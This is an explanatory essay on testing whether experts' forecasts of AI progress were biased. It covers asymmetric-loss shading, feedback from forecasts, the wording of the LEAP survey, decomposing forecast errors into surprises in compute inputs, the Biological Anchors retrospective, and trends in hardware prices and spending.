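A forecaster may know the mean and deliberately report something lower. An academic who predicts a breakthrough that never comes may look gullible, while one who is too cautious makes the same mistake as many others. A founder who is raising money has an incentive to report something higher.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, represent such incentives with a cost that depends on the sign of the error e:

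cost = α × e² if e is positive, (1 − α) × e² if e is negative

When α is 0.5, both kinds of miss cost the same. When it is 0.4, forecasting too high costs one and a half times as much as forecasting too low by the same amount. The forecast that minimises the expected cost satisfies

α = E[size of negative errors] / E[size of all errors]

where positive errors count as zero in the numerator. The average signed error is then (1 − 2α) times the average absolute error. With α at 0.4, a rational forecaster's average signed error is a fifth of their average absolute error.

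This lets us calculate how much worse an error in one direction must be than an equal error in the other to justify a given lean. The table assumes normally distributed outcomes with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Cost of forecasting too high, relative to too low | Best amount to shade the forecast down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 1.5 | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 4.4 points |
| 9 | 8.6 points |

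Shading by 10 points would require a ratio of about 13. Mild embarrassment about hype can therefore explain a little shading but not a lot, unless forecasters are very uncertain.

The formula also shows how easily this explanation fits a short record, since some value of α will fit any average error. In the AI Digest survey, the only negative error among the four benchmarks was 7.1 points, out of a total of 40.4 points of error, so the estimate of α is 0.18. Taken literally, that estimate means respondents considered forecasting too high nearly five times as bad as forecasting too low, but four errors are too few to distinguish such a preference from luck.

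Elliott and colleagues' test avoids this circularity by estimating α under different conditions. For example, negative errors might make up 10% of a forecaster's total absolute error in forecasts made after one that was too low, and 50% in those made after one that was too high. These shares imply α values of 0.1 and 0.5. If the gap is too large to be chance, no single attitude to risk explains both values, and the forecaster is misusing the information in the previous error.

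Elliott and colleagues applied the test to 108 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each forecast US output growth, before adjusting for inflation, for at least 20 quarters. Ninety forecast too little growth on average. When the researchers assumed that forecasters considered forecasting too high and too low equally bad (α = 0.5), between 19 and 56 failed the test of rationality at the 5% level, depending on which of seven sets of information was used. When they let α vary, nobody failed with four of the sets, and about as many failed as chance would produce with most of the others. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so forecasters would only need to consider one kind of error modestly worse than the other to pass the test.

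That doesn't prove the forecasters deliberately shifted their answers. The 90 who tended to forecast low faced many of the same shocks, and Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power with so few forecasts per person. They also looked at a smaller survey that records where forecasters work. There they tested the joint hypothesis that a forecaster is rational and treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad. They rejected it at the 10% level for six of 15 forecasters in banking, one of 12 in industry and none of six academics. This is consistent with employers creating the incentive to shift forecasts, though the groups are tiny.

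LEAP allows a rough test of whether employers' incentives affect AI forecasts. If the effect were strong, people in the AI industry should forecast faster progress than academics or policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the groups were small and rarely significant. But the comparison could miss an effect if the groups share an incentive, or if differences in incentives offset differences in belief.

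Researchers can check for shading by asking forecasters for a full distribution as well as a headline number. A headline number well below the centre of a forecaster's distribution suggests shading, unless the distribution is skewed enough to explain the gap. A careful forecaster could shade the distribution too, so a stronger check is to randomly assign people to answer anonymously or under their own names. If the named group forecasts slower progress, concern for reputation is affecting the answers.

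### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy, and dislikes both kinds of miss equally, can still do best with a biased forecast if people act on it. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, use the example of a central bank whose staff forecast inflation and whose policymakers respond by changing interest rates. In the simplest version of their model,

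y = θ + x(T − f) + ε

where y is inflation, θ is what it would average without a response, T is the target, f is the forecast and ε is noise with variance σ². The strength of the response is x. The staff know its average μ and its variance τ², but not its actual value. Their expected squared error is

τ²(T − f)² + [θ + μ(T − f) − f]² + σ²

The first term is the uncertainty that the policymakers' response adds. It shrinks as the forecast approaches the target, because a forecast at the target prompts no response. The second term is the squared bias.

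Suppose the target is 2%, inflation would be 6% without a response, and the strength of the response has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unbiased forecast is then 4.67%, and the first two terms add up to 1.78. A forecast of 4.4% leads to average inflation of 4.8%, a bias of +0.4 points, but it is more accurate overall because the two terms add up to only 1.60. If the staff knew exactly how strong the response would be, the first term would be zero and the best forecast would be unbiased.

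The bias pulls forecasts towards the target, so they are too low when inflation would otherwise be above the target and too high when it would be below. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest that this may help explain why the errors in the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts changed sign over the decades. Capistrán Carmona attributed the sign change to a change in how harmful overpredicting inflation was relative to underpredicting it.

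This could explain low forecasts of AI progress only if investors responded to the forecasts and their money bought computation that affected results before the target date. Forecasters would also have to anticipate that response without knowing how strong it would be. An ordinary panelist has no reason to take investors' response into account, because one answer among 339 barely moves LEAP's median, but someone writing a widely read forecast might.

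Investment would probably also work in the opposite direction to monetary policy, because a forecast of fast progress attracts money, which speeds progress further. Reversing the sign of the response in the model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a forecast of a 10-point gain on a benchmark leaves investors' plans unchanged, and each forecast point above that attracts enough money to add an average of 0.2 points to the actual gain, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the gain would otherwise be 20 points, the best forecast is too low by only 0.6 points on average. Investors would probably respond far less strongly than this to any one forecast, so feedback of this kind is unlikely to account for large misses.

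Organisers could check by keeping some forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, since a forecast nobody reads can't influence investment. They could also ask forecasters for the expected score at several specified levels of investment.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

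Readers of the report objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert might think that rapid progress has a 20% chance, that 80% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario if it happened, and that 10% would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is then

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Another expert might give rapid progress a 50% chance but think the panel would be hard to convince, expecting 45% of its members to choose the scenario if it happened and 3% if it didn't. The expected share is again 24%. An evaluator who treated both answers as probabilities would find the first expert slightly too bold and the second far too cautious, even though they gave the same answer and either could be right.

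The choice between mean and median also matters here. The first expert's median share is 10%, because the expert thinks rapid progress probably won't happen. LEAP scored this question by squared error, so the expert would expect to score best on average by reporting the mean, 24%, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey. At least one respondent later said he had misread the question as asking for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

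The institute's researchers defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas votes can be counted and accurate answers rewarded. They also noted that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. But they accepted the criticism of the wording and corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Even with this correction, we can't tell what each respondent meant.

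A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used similar scenarios but asked respondents how likely each one was. Economists on average gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, whereas LEAP's experts had expected those two scenarios to receive 72% of votes. The respondents and dates also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the wording. Measuring that effect would require asking the same people for both their probability of each scenario and the share of votes they would expect it to receive if it came true.

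LEAP used a clearer question in spring 2026, one that asked for a probability and could be settled by counting panelists' votes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert said 80%.

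## Splitting a forecast error into input surprises and a remainder

If AI forecasts were too low because developers spent more on computation than anyone expected, spending records should show it. An evaluator who also knows what the forecasters expected developers to spend can estimate how much the extra money raised the outcome, and subtract that amount from the error. The evaluator can do the same for hardware prices and algorithms. The remainder of the error excludes these surprises, so it is a better guide to whether forecasters misjudge AI itself.

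### The method

There are five steps.

1. When people make a forecast, ask what they expect for each input. For AI the main inputs are spending on computation, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computation.
2. After the target date, measure what happened to each input.
3. Estimate the response, meaning how much the outcome changes when an input changes by a given amount.
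4. Multiply the input surprises by the response and subtract the result from the signed error.
5. Do this for every target period and test whether the average remainder error is zero.

The three inputs are easy to combine because they multiply. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses the identity

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. Epoch AI divides the inputs in the same way in one of its forecasting models.

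Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the surprises in the three inputs simply add up:

x = log(S/S′) + log(P/P′) + log(A/A′)

Here S is spending, P is computation per dollar, A is algorithmic efficiency, and the primes mark what forecasters expected. With logarithms to base 10, the total surprise x is in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If e is the signed error and β is the response, the remainder error is

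r = e − βx

### A three-year example

Suppose a panel forecasts a benchmark score three years ahead and also states how fast it expects each input to grow.

| | Expected yearly factor | Actual yearly factor | Surprise after three years (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Effective compute | 6.75 | 11.25 | 0.67 |

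The figure for spending is 3 × log(3/2), or 0.53. Developers end up with 4.6 times as much effective compute as the panel expected, mostly because of the extra spending.

The panel forecast a score of 50% and the best system reached 73%, an error of 1.0 logit. How much of this error the input surprises explain depends on how strongly the score responds to inputs.

| Response (logits per order of magnitude) | Explained by inputs | Remainder error |
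|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

If the response is 1.0, a third of the error remains, and if it is 1.5, none does. If it is 2.0, the remainder is negative, which means the panel expected too much progress for any given amount of effective compute, and its forecast was too low only because of the surge in inputs.

The remainder can include a mistaken belief about the response. The panel expected effective compute to grow by 2.49 orders of magnitude. If the true response was 1.0 but the panel assumed 0.87, its forecast would have been too low by 0.13 × 2.49, or about 0.33 logits, even if every input had grown exactly as expected. Such a mistake could last for years. But the remainder also includes luck, such as an unexpected discovery that suits one benchmark, so a single remainder is no better evidence of bias than a single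 error.

Removing the input surprises makes a test for bias over several periods more powerful, because they are common shocks. If they cause three-quarters of the variance in yearly errors, removing them halves the standard deviation of those errors, which also halves the smallest bias the test can reliably detect. In the earlier example with four years of data, the smallest detectable bias falls from 14 points to 7.

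The average input surprise also needs a test, because a habit of underestimating funding is a bias that doesn't show up in the remainder. It needs a different correction from a bias that does.

### Wrong emissions or wrong physics

Climate scientists have a similar problem. A global warming projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong, or because people emit more or less greenhouse gas than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 onwards with observed temperatures. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was sooner.

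They first compared the warming itself. Then they compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, in watts per square metre. The second measure is

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is in degrees, and it corresponds to β in the AI example. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed on warming alone, and 14 passed on the implied response.

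The best-known projection to benefit from this split was Scenario B of a 1988 NASA model, which the climate scientist James Hansen and his co-authors considered their most plausible. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% too fast. Since 1.54 / 1.27 is about 1.21, the model produced roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Part of that gap arises because the projections use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which lowers the measured trend by about 7%.

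Adjusting for inputs did not make every projection look better. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant doing no better than a forecast of no change. Scores averaged 0.69 for both warming and the implied response. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 on warming but only 0.41 on the implied response. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the heat that the oceans slowly absorb, which made the response too strong. It also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak, and the two errors cancelled. An AI panel's average error could likewise be near zero because the panel expected too much spending and too little progress from that spending.

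Even in physics, the method is limited by its assumption that temperature responds linearly to forcing. Hansen's Scenario C, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000, failed the test on the implied response even though it used the same model as Scenario B. A response estimated under one set of conditions may not apply when the forecast inputs differ greatly from the actual ones, and AI inputs have sometimes differed from expectations by a factor of ten or more.

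Climate modellers make projections for stated emissions, and Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody can expect them to predict human behaviour. But a survey that asks AI experts for next year's best score, without mentioning funding, leaves them to forecast the funding too. Removing the input surprises from their errors therefore tests only part of what they were asked to forecast.

### US energy projections

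Since the early 1980s, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published projections of the country's energy use. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), these projections describe what could happen under specific assumptions, including paths for oil prices and gross domestic product (GDP) developed outside the agency. Because the assumptions are public, other researchers can check how much of each error came from the assumptions.

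O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, used an identity much like the one for effective compute:

energy use = GDP × energy intensity

where energy intensity is the energy used per dollar of GDP. Projections made 10 to 13 years ahead missed total energy use by an average of only about 4%, and tended to be too low. But for horizons of ten years or more, projected GDP was too high by over 15% and projected energy intensity too low by over 15%. To see how such errors combine, suppose GDP is 17% too high and intensity 18% too low. Multiplying 1.17 by 0.82 gives 0.96, so the projection of energy use is only 4% too low.

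They found no sign of improvement in any of the three since 1982. Both components were consistently wrong, but anyone who looked only at total energy use would have had little reason to fix either.

An identity shows where the errors are, but it can't show whether better GDP forecasts would have led to better energy forecasts, because energy intensity may itself depend on growth. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, by Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern, instead controls for the input errors statistically, using 22 years of projections made one to five years ahead. After allowing for errors in GDP, oil prices and the weather, it finds that EIA still underestimated total demand by an average of 2% per year, a remainder that those three inputs don't explain. For individual fuels and sectors, the errors often kept the same direction and reached 7% per year.

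The main cause of a forecast error can also change with the forecast horizon. O'Neill and Desai describe a 1994 study by Hillard Huntington of oil price forecasts made in 1980. The forecasts for 1990 were wrong by a factor of two to three. In the first half of the decade, the errors came mainly from inputs, especially GDP and oil supply from outside OPEC. In the late 1980s, they came mainly from models in which demand reacted too little to prices. An evaluator who stopped in 1985 would have attributed the errors to the inputs and missed the models' mistake about demand.

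### Biological Anchors, parameter by parameter

The best-documented AI forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take, using biological comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers could afford it. Her median date was around 2050, which most people who follow the field now think is much too late.

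*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates. It relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, which extended hers and used similar inputs. The actual figures come from Epoch AI's data and projections. The expected growth in physical computation below follows from the other two forecasts.

| | Forecast yearly factor | Later estimate | Surprise per year (orders of magnitude) |
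|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| Physical computation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.47 |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the surprise. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, and part of the surprise in physical computation came from the length of training runs, which the forecasts left out. Running the same chips for longer gives more computation without more hardware. Over five years, a surprise of 0.47 orders of magnitude a year adds up to 2.4, or about 230 times as much effective compute as expected.

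When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its estimate for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. The retrospective concludes that the structure of Cotra's forecast was sound and that one badly estimated input caused the error. The claim about structure is harder to test, because artificial general intelligence has not arrived and the remainder can't be calculated without an outcome. The new date agrees with what many people now expect, but their expectations may rest on the same data.

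Cotra explained how she arrived at her figure for algorithmic progress, which makes it easier to examine whether the surprise there was a shock or a bias. Her main source was a study that retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the 2012 system AlexNet. The requirement halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.68 a year. She then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI.

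Her yearly surprise of 0.36 has two parts. About 0.11 comes from her own adjustment of 1.68 to 1.3. The other 0.25 comes from the gap between 1.68 and 3.0, which arose because image recognition was a poor guide to the most advanced systems. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Only the adjustment resembles the habit of trimming described earlier, and she gave reasons for it. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

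Cotra's inputs were mostly single numbers, which makes it hard to say how surprised she should have been. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected at the time that her final distribution of dates therefore left out uncertainty about prices, algorithms and spending. (It also judged her hardware forecast too optimistic, so it did not find all her inputs too cautious.) According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. If she had given a range for algorithmic efficiency, an evaluator could now check whether it included 3.0. Surveys should therefore ask for ranges for the inputs as well as the outcome.

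### Asking for conditional forecasts in advance

Instead of estimating the response afterwards, evaluators can ask forecasters for it. A conditional forecast is a forecast of the outcome on the assumption that something else happens first. Suppose a panel sees a 75% chance that spending will double each year and a 25% chance that it will triple. It expects a benchmark score of 50% if spending doubles and 62% if it triples. Its overall forecast should be the weighted average:

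0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 62 = 53

If spending triples and the score is 73%, the total error in the panel's 53% forecast is +20 points. Nine of those points are the increase the panel expected from tripled spending, which raised its forecast to 62%. The other 11 are the error in that 62% forecast. The calculation needs no outside estimate of how spending affects the score, but the 11 points include any error in the panel's own estimate of that effect.

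Karger and colleagues used conditional forecasts in their 2026 study of AI's economic effects for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and the general public. Respondents forecast economic growth, the share of adults in the labour force and other US figures for 2030 and 2050, once for the future they expected and once each assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

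The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year overall. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, where systems outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Once it is clear which scenario came closest, evaluators can score the forecasts made for that scenario. If an economist who expected slow AI progress and modest growth turns out to be wrong, the conditional forecasts will show whether the mistake was about AI, its effect on the economy, or both.

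Karger and colleagues used the experts' answers to split up their disagreement about the long-run economy. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Many of their eventual errors may therefore come from misjudging how the economy responds to AI, and correcting for the pace of AI will not remove those errors.

That study treats AI progress as the input. To test forecasts of AI progress itself, a survey would have to ask questions that are conditional on spending, prices or computation. Such questions are rare and have several weaknesses.

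One problem is that forecasters can infer more from a condition than it states. If the condition is that spending on AI has tripled every year, a sensible forecaster will infer that earlier results were good enough to attract the money, and will raise the forecast for that reason too. The gap between the panel's 50% and 62% would then be larger than the effect of the money alone, and subtracting it from the forecast error would remove some of the error that came from underestimating progress. A survey can reduce the problem by giving the extra money a cause unrelated to AI results, such as a government grant decided years earlier, but that condition will probably never be met.

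Evaluators can also score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. Forecasters who consider rapid spending growth unlikely may give little thought to the question about it, which is the one evaluators will score if spending surges. The number of questions also grows quickly, since three levels each of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency make 27 combinations for every benchmark. Asking about three levels of effective compute instead would take only three questions per benchmark, but it would require a measure of effective compute that everyone accepts.

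It can be hard to judge which broad scenario has occurred. Karger and colleagues told respondents that AI might progress slowly in some areas and quickly in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best on balance. A condition such as "the largest training run costs over $10 billion" is easier to check.

Finally, people's answers may be inconsistent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first. Conditional questions require more arithmetic than this, so organisers should check that each person's conditional forecasts average to their overall forecast, and let respondents revise their answers if the forecasts don't match.

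### When progress attracts funding

Investors put in more money when AI systems do well, though the example has so far treated spending as independent of AI progress. This is different from investors reacting to forecasts, which the previous section covered. A panel that underestimates progress will therefore underestimate funding too, and subtracting the effect of the unexpected funding can hide part of its mistake.

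Two equations describe the problem:

e = βx + v

x = ke + w

As before, e is the error in logits, x is the input surprise and β is the response of progress to inputs. We add k, which is how strongly inputs respond to unexpected progress. The part of the error that does not come from inputs is v, and the part of the input surprise that has other causes, such as a change in interest rates, is w.

Suppose β is 1.0, k is 0.4 and w is zero, so any funding surprise was a response to progress. The panel underestimated progress by 0.6 logits for reasons unrelated to funding. The better results attracted more money, which improved results further and raised the total error to 0.6 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.0 logit. The input surprise is 0.4 orders of magnitude. Subtracting its effect leaves 0.6 logits, although the panel's mistake about progress caused the whole error.

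Whether the missing 0.4 should count as bias depends on what the panel could have known. If it was clear that good results would attract money, a panel that expected good results would have expected the money too.

The same feedback distorts estimates of the response. If an evaluator estimates β by regressing errors on input surprises, the estimate also reflects money that followed progress. With the values above, and with v and w independent and equally variable, the estimated response in a large sample would be about 1.2 instead of 1.0. If v has twice the standard deviation of w, the estimate would be about 1.6. The remainder error would then shrink from 0.6 to 0.37, and an evaluator could easily dismiss it as noise.

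Like spending, algorithms and hardware can respond to AI progress. In Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, AI systems take over a growing share of the research on both, so both improve faster as AI improves. In the model's best-guess scenario, it takes about 12 years without help from AI, and about five with it, to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of mental tasks to AI that can automate all of them. If feedback of that size appears, someone who subtracts every surprise in algorithmic efficiency will also subtract much of the progress they want to test.

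Evaluators can partly solve this problem by checking when developers committed their money. Money committed before the unexpected results can't be a response to them, so evaluators can subtract its effect and leave the effect of later funding in the error. They can also estimate how progress responds to inputs using only input changes with a clear outside cause, such as a fire at a chip factory.

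It is simpler to report the remainder both with and without subtracting the effect of extra spending. In the three-year example with a response of 1.0, subtracting the effects of both spending and hardware prices leaves 0.33 logits, while subtracting only the effect of hardware prices leaves 0.86. The first figure assumes that all the extra spending was an outside shock, and the second assumes that progress caused all of it. If both remainders are clearly above zero over many periods, the case for bias doesn't depend on why investors spent more. If only the second is, the evaluator needs evidence about what caused the extra spending.

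### When nobody recorded the expected inputs

Splitting the error requires knowing what the forecasters expected for the inputs, which most AI surveys did not record. An evaluator might assume that respondents expected past trends to continue, or use someone else's published expectations. The remainder then depends partly on expectations the respondents may not have held.

The choice of substitute can make a large difference to the remainder. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is one of the few tournaments that asked about inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the median answers of 31 or 32 superforecasters with Cotra's assumptions. The superforecasters expected the computation for the largest AI experiment to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. The two figures differ by 1.5 orders of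 magnitude, more than twice the input surprise in the three-year example. With a response of 1.0, replacing one figure with the other would change the remainder by about 1.5 logits.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Cotra's forecast was for a date one year later, and she thought the most expensive system would probably be one that its developer had not released. According to Hadshar, the two forecasts are still about an order of magnitude apart after allowing for unreleased systems. Other inputs were even harder to compare. The tournament asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament also asked about algorithmic efficiency on image recognition, the same narrow task that misled Cotra.

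The tournament also shows why a test needs the forecasters' own view of how AI progress responds to inputs, as well as the inputs they expected. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' own median for transformative AI by that date was 3.75%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the tournament defined transformative AI by economic growth, which being able to afford the computation doesn't guarantee. But the gap is too wide for pessimism about inputs to be the main reason for their low forecast. They must also have doubted that so much computation would be enough, or that such a system would transform the economy so quickly.

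For old surveys, the best sources for what respondents expected about inputs are the comments they wrote at the time and the input forecasts that similar people published in the same months. Asking people now what they expected in 2022 would be less reliable, because they know what happened. When no good source exists, an evaluator can calculate the remainder under several plausible sets of expectations and report the range. If the range includes zero, the evaluator can't tell from the old survey whether respondents misjudged AI progress or only its inputs.

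### How uncertain the response is

Even with perfect records of the inputs, the remainder depends on the estimate of β. Suppose that estimate is 1.0 logits per order of magnitude in the three-year example, with a standard error of 0.25. The remainder of 0.33 then has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.66, before allowing for any other source of error.

More years of data don't remove this uncertainty if the evaluator uses the same β for all of them, because a mistake in it pushes every remainder in the same direction. The standard error of the average remainder is approximately

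√(σ²/T + x̄² × SE(β)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the remainders, T is the number of independent periods and x̄ is the average input surprise. The table assumes an average remainder of 0.33, a σ of 0.4 and an average input surprise of 0.67.

| Independent periods | Test statistic if β is known | Test statistic if β has a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

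With 16 periods, the remainder would be clear evidence of bias if the response β were known, but it isn't significant once we include the uncertainty in β.

β can be estimated by regressing the forecast errors on the input surprises, in which case the constant is the average remainder. This works poorly when the surprises all run in one direction. Suppose the input surprises in four years are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. No year has a surprise near zero, so the regression has to extrapolate to estimate the error without one. The standard error of the constant is nearly six times as large as it would be if β were known. A few years in which inputs grew as expected, or more slowly, would improve the estimate more than many further years of surges.

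It is better to estimate the response from other data, ideally from before the forecasts. Evaluators can compare the benchmark scores of systems trained at about the same time with different amounts of computation. They should do this separately for each kind of benchmark, since extra computation may help much more with mathematics than with robotics. As Scenario C illustrates, the resulting estimate may not hold for surges far outside the range of those data.

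Subtracting surprises in algorithmic efficiency can also hide bias, because researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less computation a new system needs to match an old one's score. If they use the same benchmark that the forecasts were about, any unexpected rise in the score will count as an unexpected improvement in algorithms. Subtracting that improvement will then leave a remainder close to zero, however biased the forecasters were. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring algorithmic efficiency on other tests, or by subtracting only the effect of physical computation and leaving surprises in algorithms in the remainder.

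Evaluators can also report the β that would explain the entire error, whichever estimate of β they use. In the example, this is 1.0 / 0.67, or about 1.5 logits per order of magnitude. If the true β is well below 1.5, input surprises don't fully explain the error.

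## How much hardware prices, spending and revenue surprised forecasters

Surges in spending and falling hardware prices can excuse low forecasts of AI progress only if these changes were faster than the forecasters expected.

For each input, the errors below are log ratios of the outcome to a dated forecast, so +0.10 means the outcome was about 10% above the forecast. The sign is reversed for prices, so a positive error always means the outcome was more favourable to faster AI progress than forecast.

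### Chip prices up to 2025

Epoch AI divides the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, this measure of performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Explicit forecasts of hardware performance per dollar are scarce, but a forecaster in 2023 could have extended the trend known at the time. In a 2022 study of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (40% growth a year) for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.46 years (33% a year) for all GPUs. In the newer data, which cover 2.75 years, it grew 49% a year. Over that period, the total growth was 0.18 natural log units more than the machine learning trend would have predicted and 0.32 more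 than the trend for all GPUs.

Even that may overstate the surprise. The 49% comes from a line fitted through all 12 quarters. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, or 40% a year, which is the same as the older trend for machine learning chips. The match is partly luck, because the two studies measure performance differently. Still, there is little sign of a large surprise over the whole period.

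Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than the 2024 ones. A forecaster who expected 40% growth each year would have had errors, in natural logs, of −0.13 for 2024 and +0.31 for 2025. Blackwell chips were already on sale in the last quarter of 2024, so someone forecasting in January 2025 could have foreseen at least some of the 2025 error.

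### The 2026 memory shortage

Computation then became more expensive. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that before late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents for Nvidia's older H100 chip to drop considerably once Blackwell was widely available. Instead, the price of a one-year rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The error is −0.32 against a forecast of no change and −0.55 against a forecast of a 20% fall.

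One cause was a shortage of memory chips. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data centre operators responded by delaying or abandoning projects, which kept new capacity off the market. TrendForce, a firm that follows the chip industry, relays a report from China that an H200 system (the H100's successor) bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

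Rents kept climbing, but the size of the increase depends on the chip and the index. According to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents rose by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 160% for the H200 between January and October 2026. In October, the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, almost 30% more than the price in actual transactions, EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

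The memory shortage can't fully explain the high rents. An H100 installed in 2023 already contains its memory, so a shortage raises its rent only indirectly, by making new servers scarcer. SemiAnalysis also points to a jump in demand from people using AI systems, especially agents that work through long tasks. To the extent that this demand raises rents, the increase is a result of AI progress rather than an outside shock to it.

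AI progress did not disappoint in this period, although anyone who attributes the experts' misses to cheap hardware should have expected it to. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so most of the rise came while hardware rents were going up.

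One weakness of this test is that chips take time to affect results. Developers probably trained many of the systems released in 2026 on hardware they had bought or rented in 2025, when performance per dollar was improving quickly. But the 2025 surprise was only +0.31, and falling prices cannot explain results that beat forecasts by years. Developers could also have paid the higher prices if they had far more money than expected.

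### Capital spending

The companies that run the largest data centres, known as hyperscalers, had more money. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Stock market analysts regularly forecast their capital spending, so it is the best-documented input.

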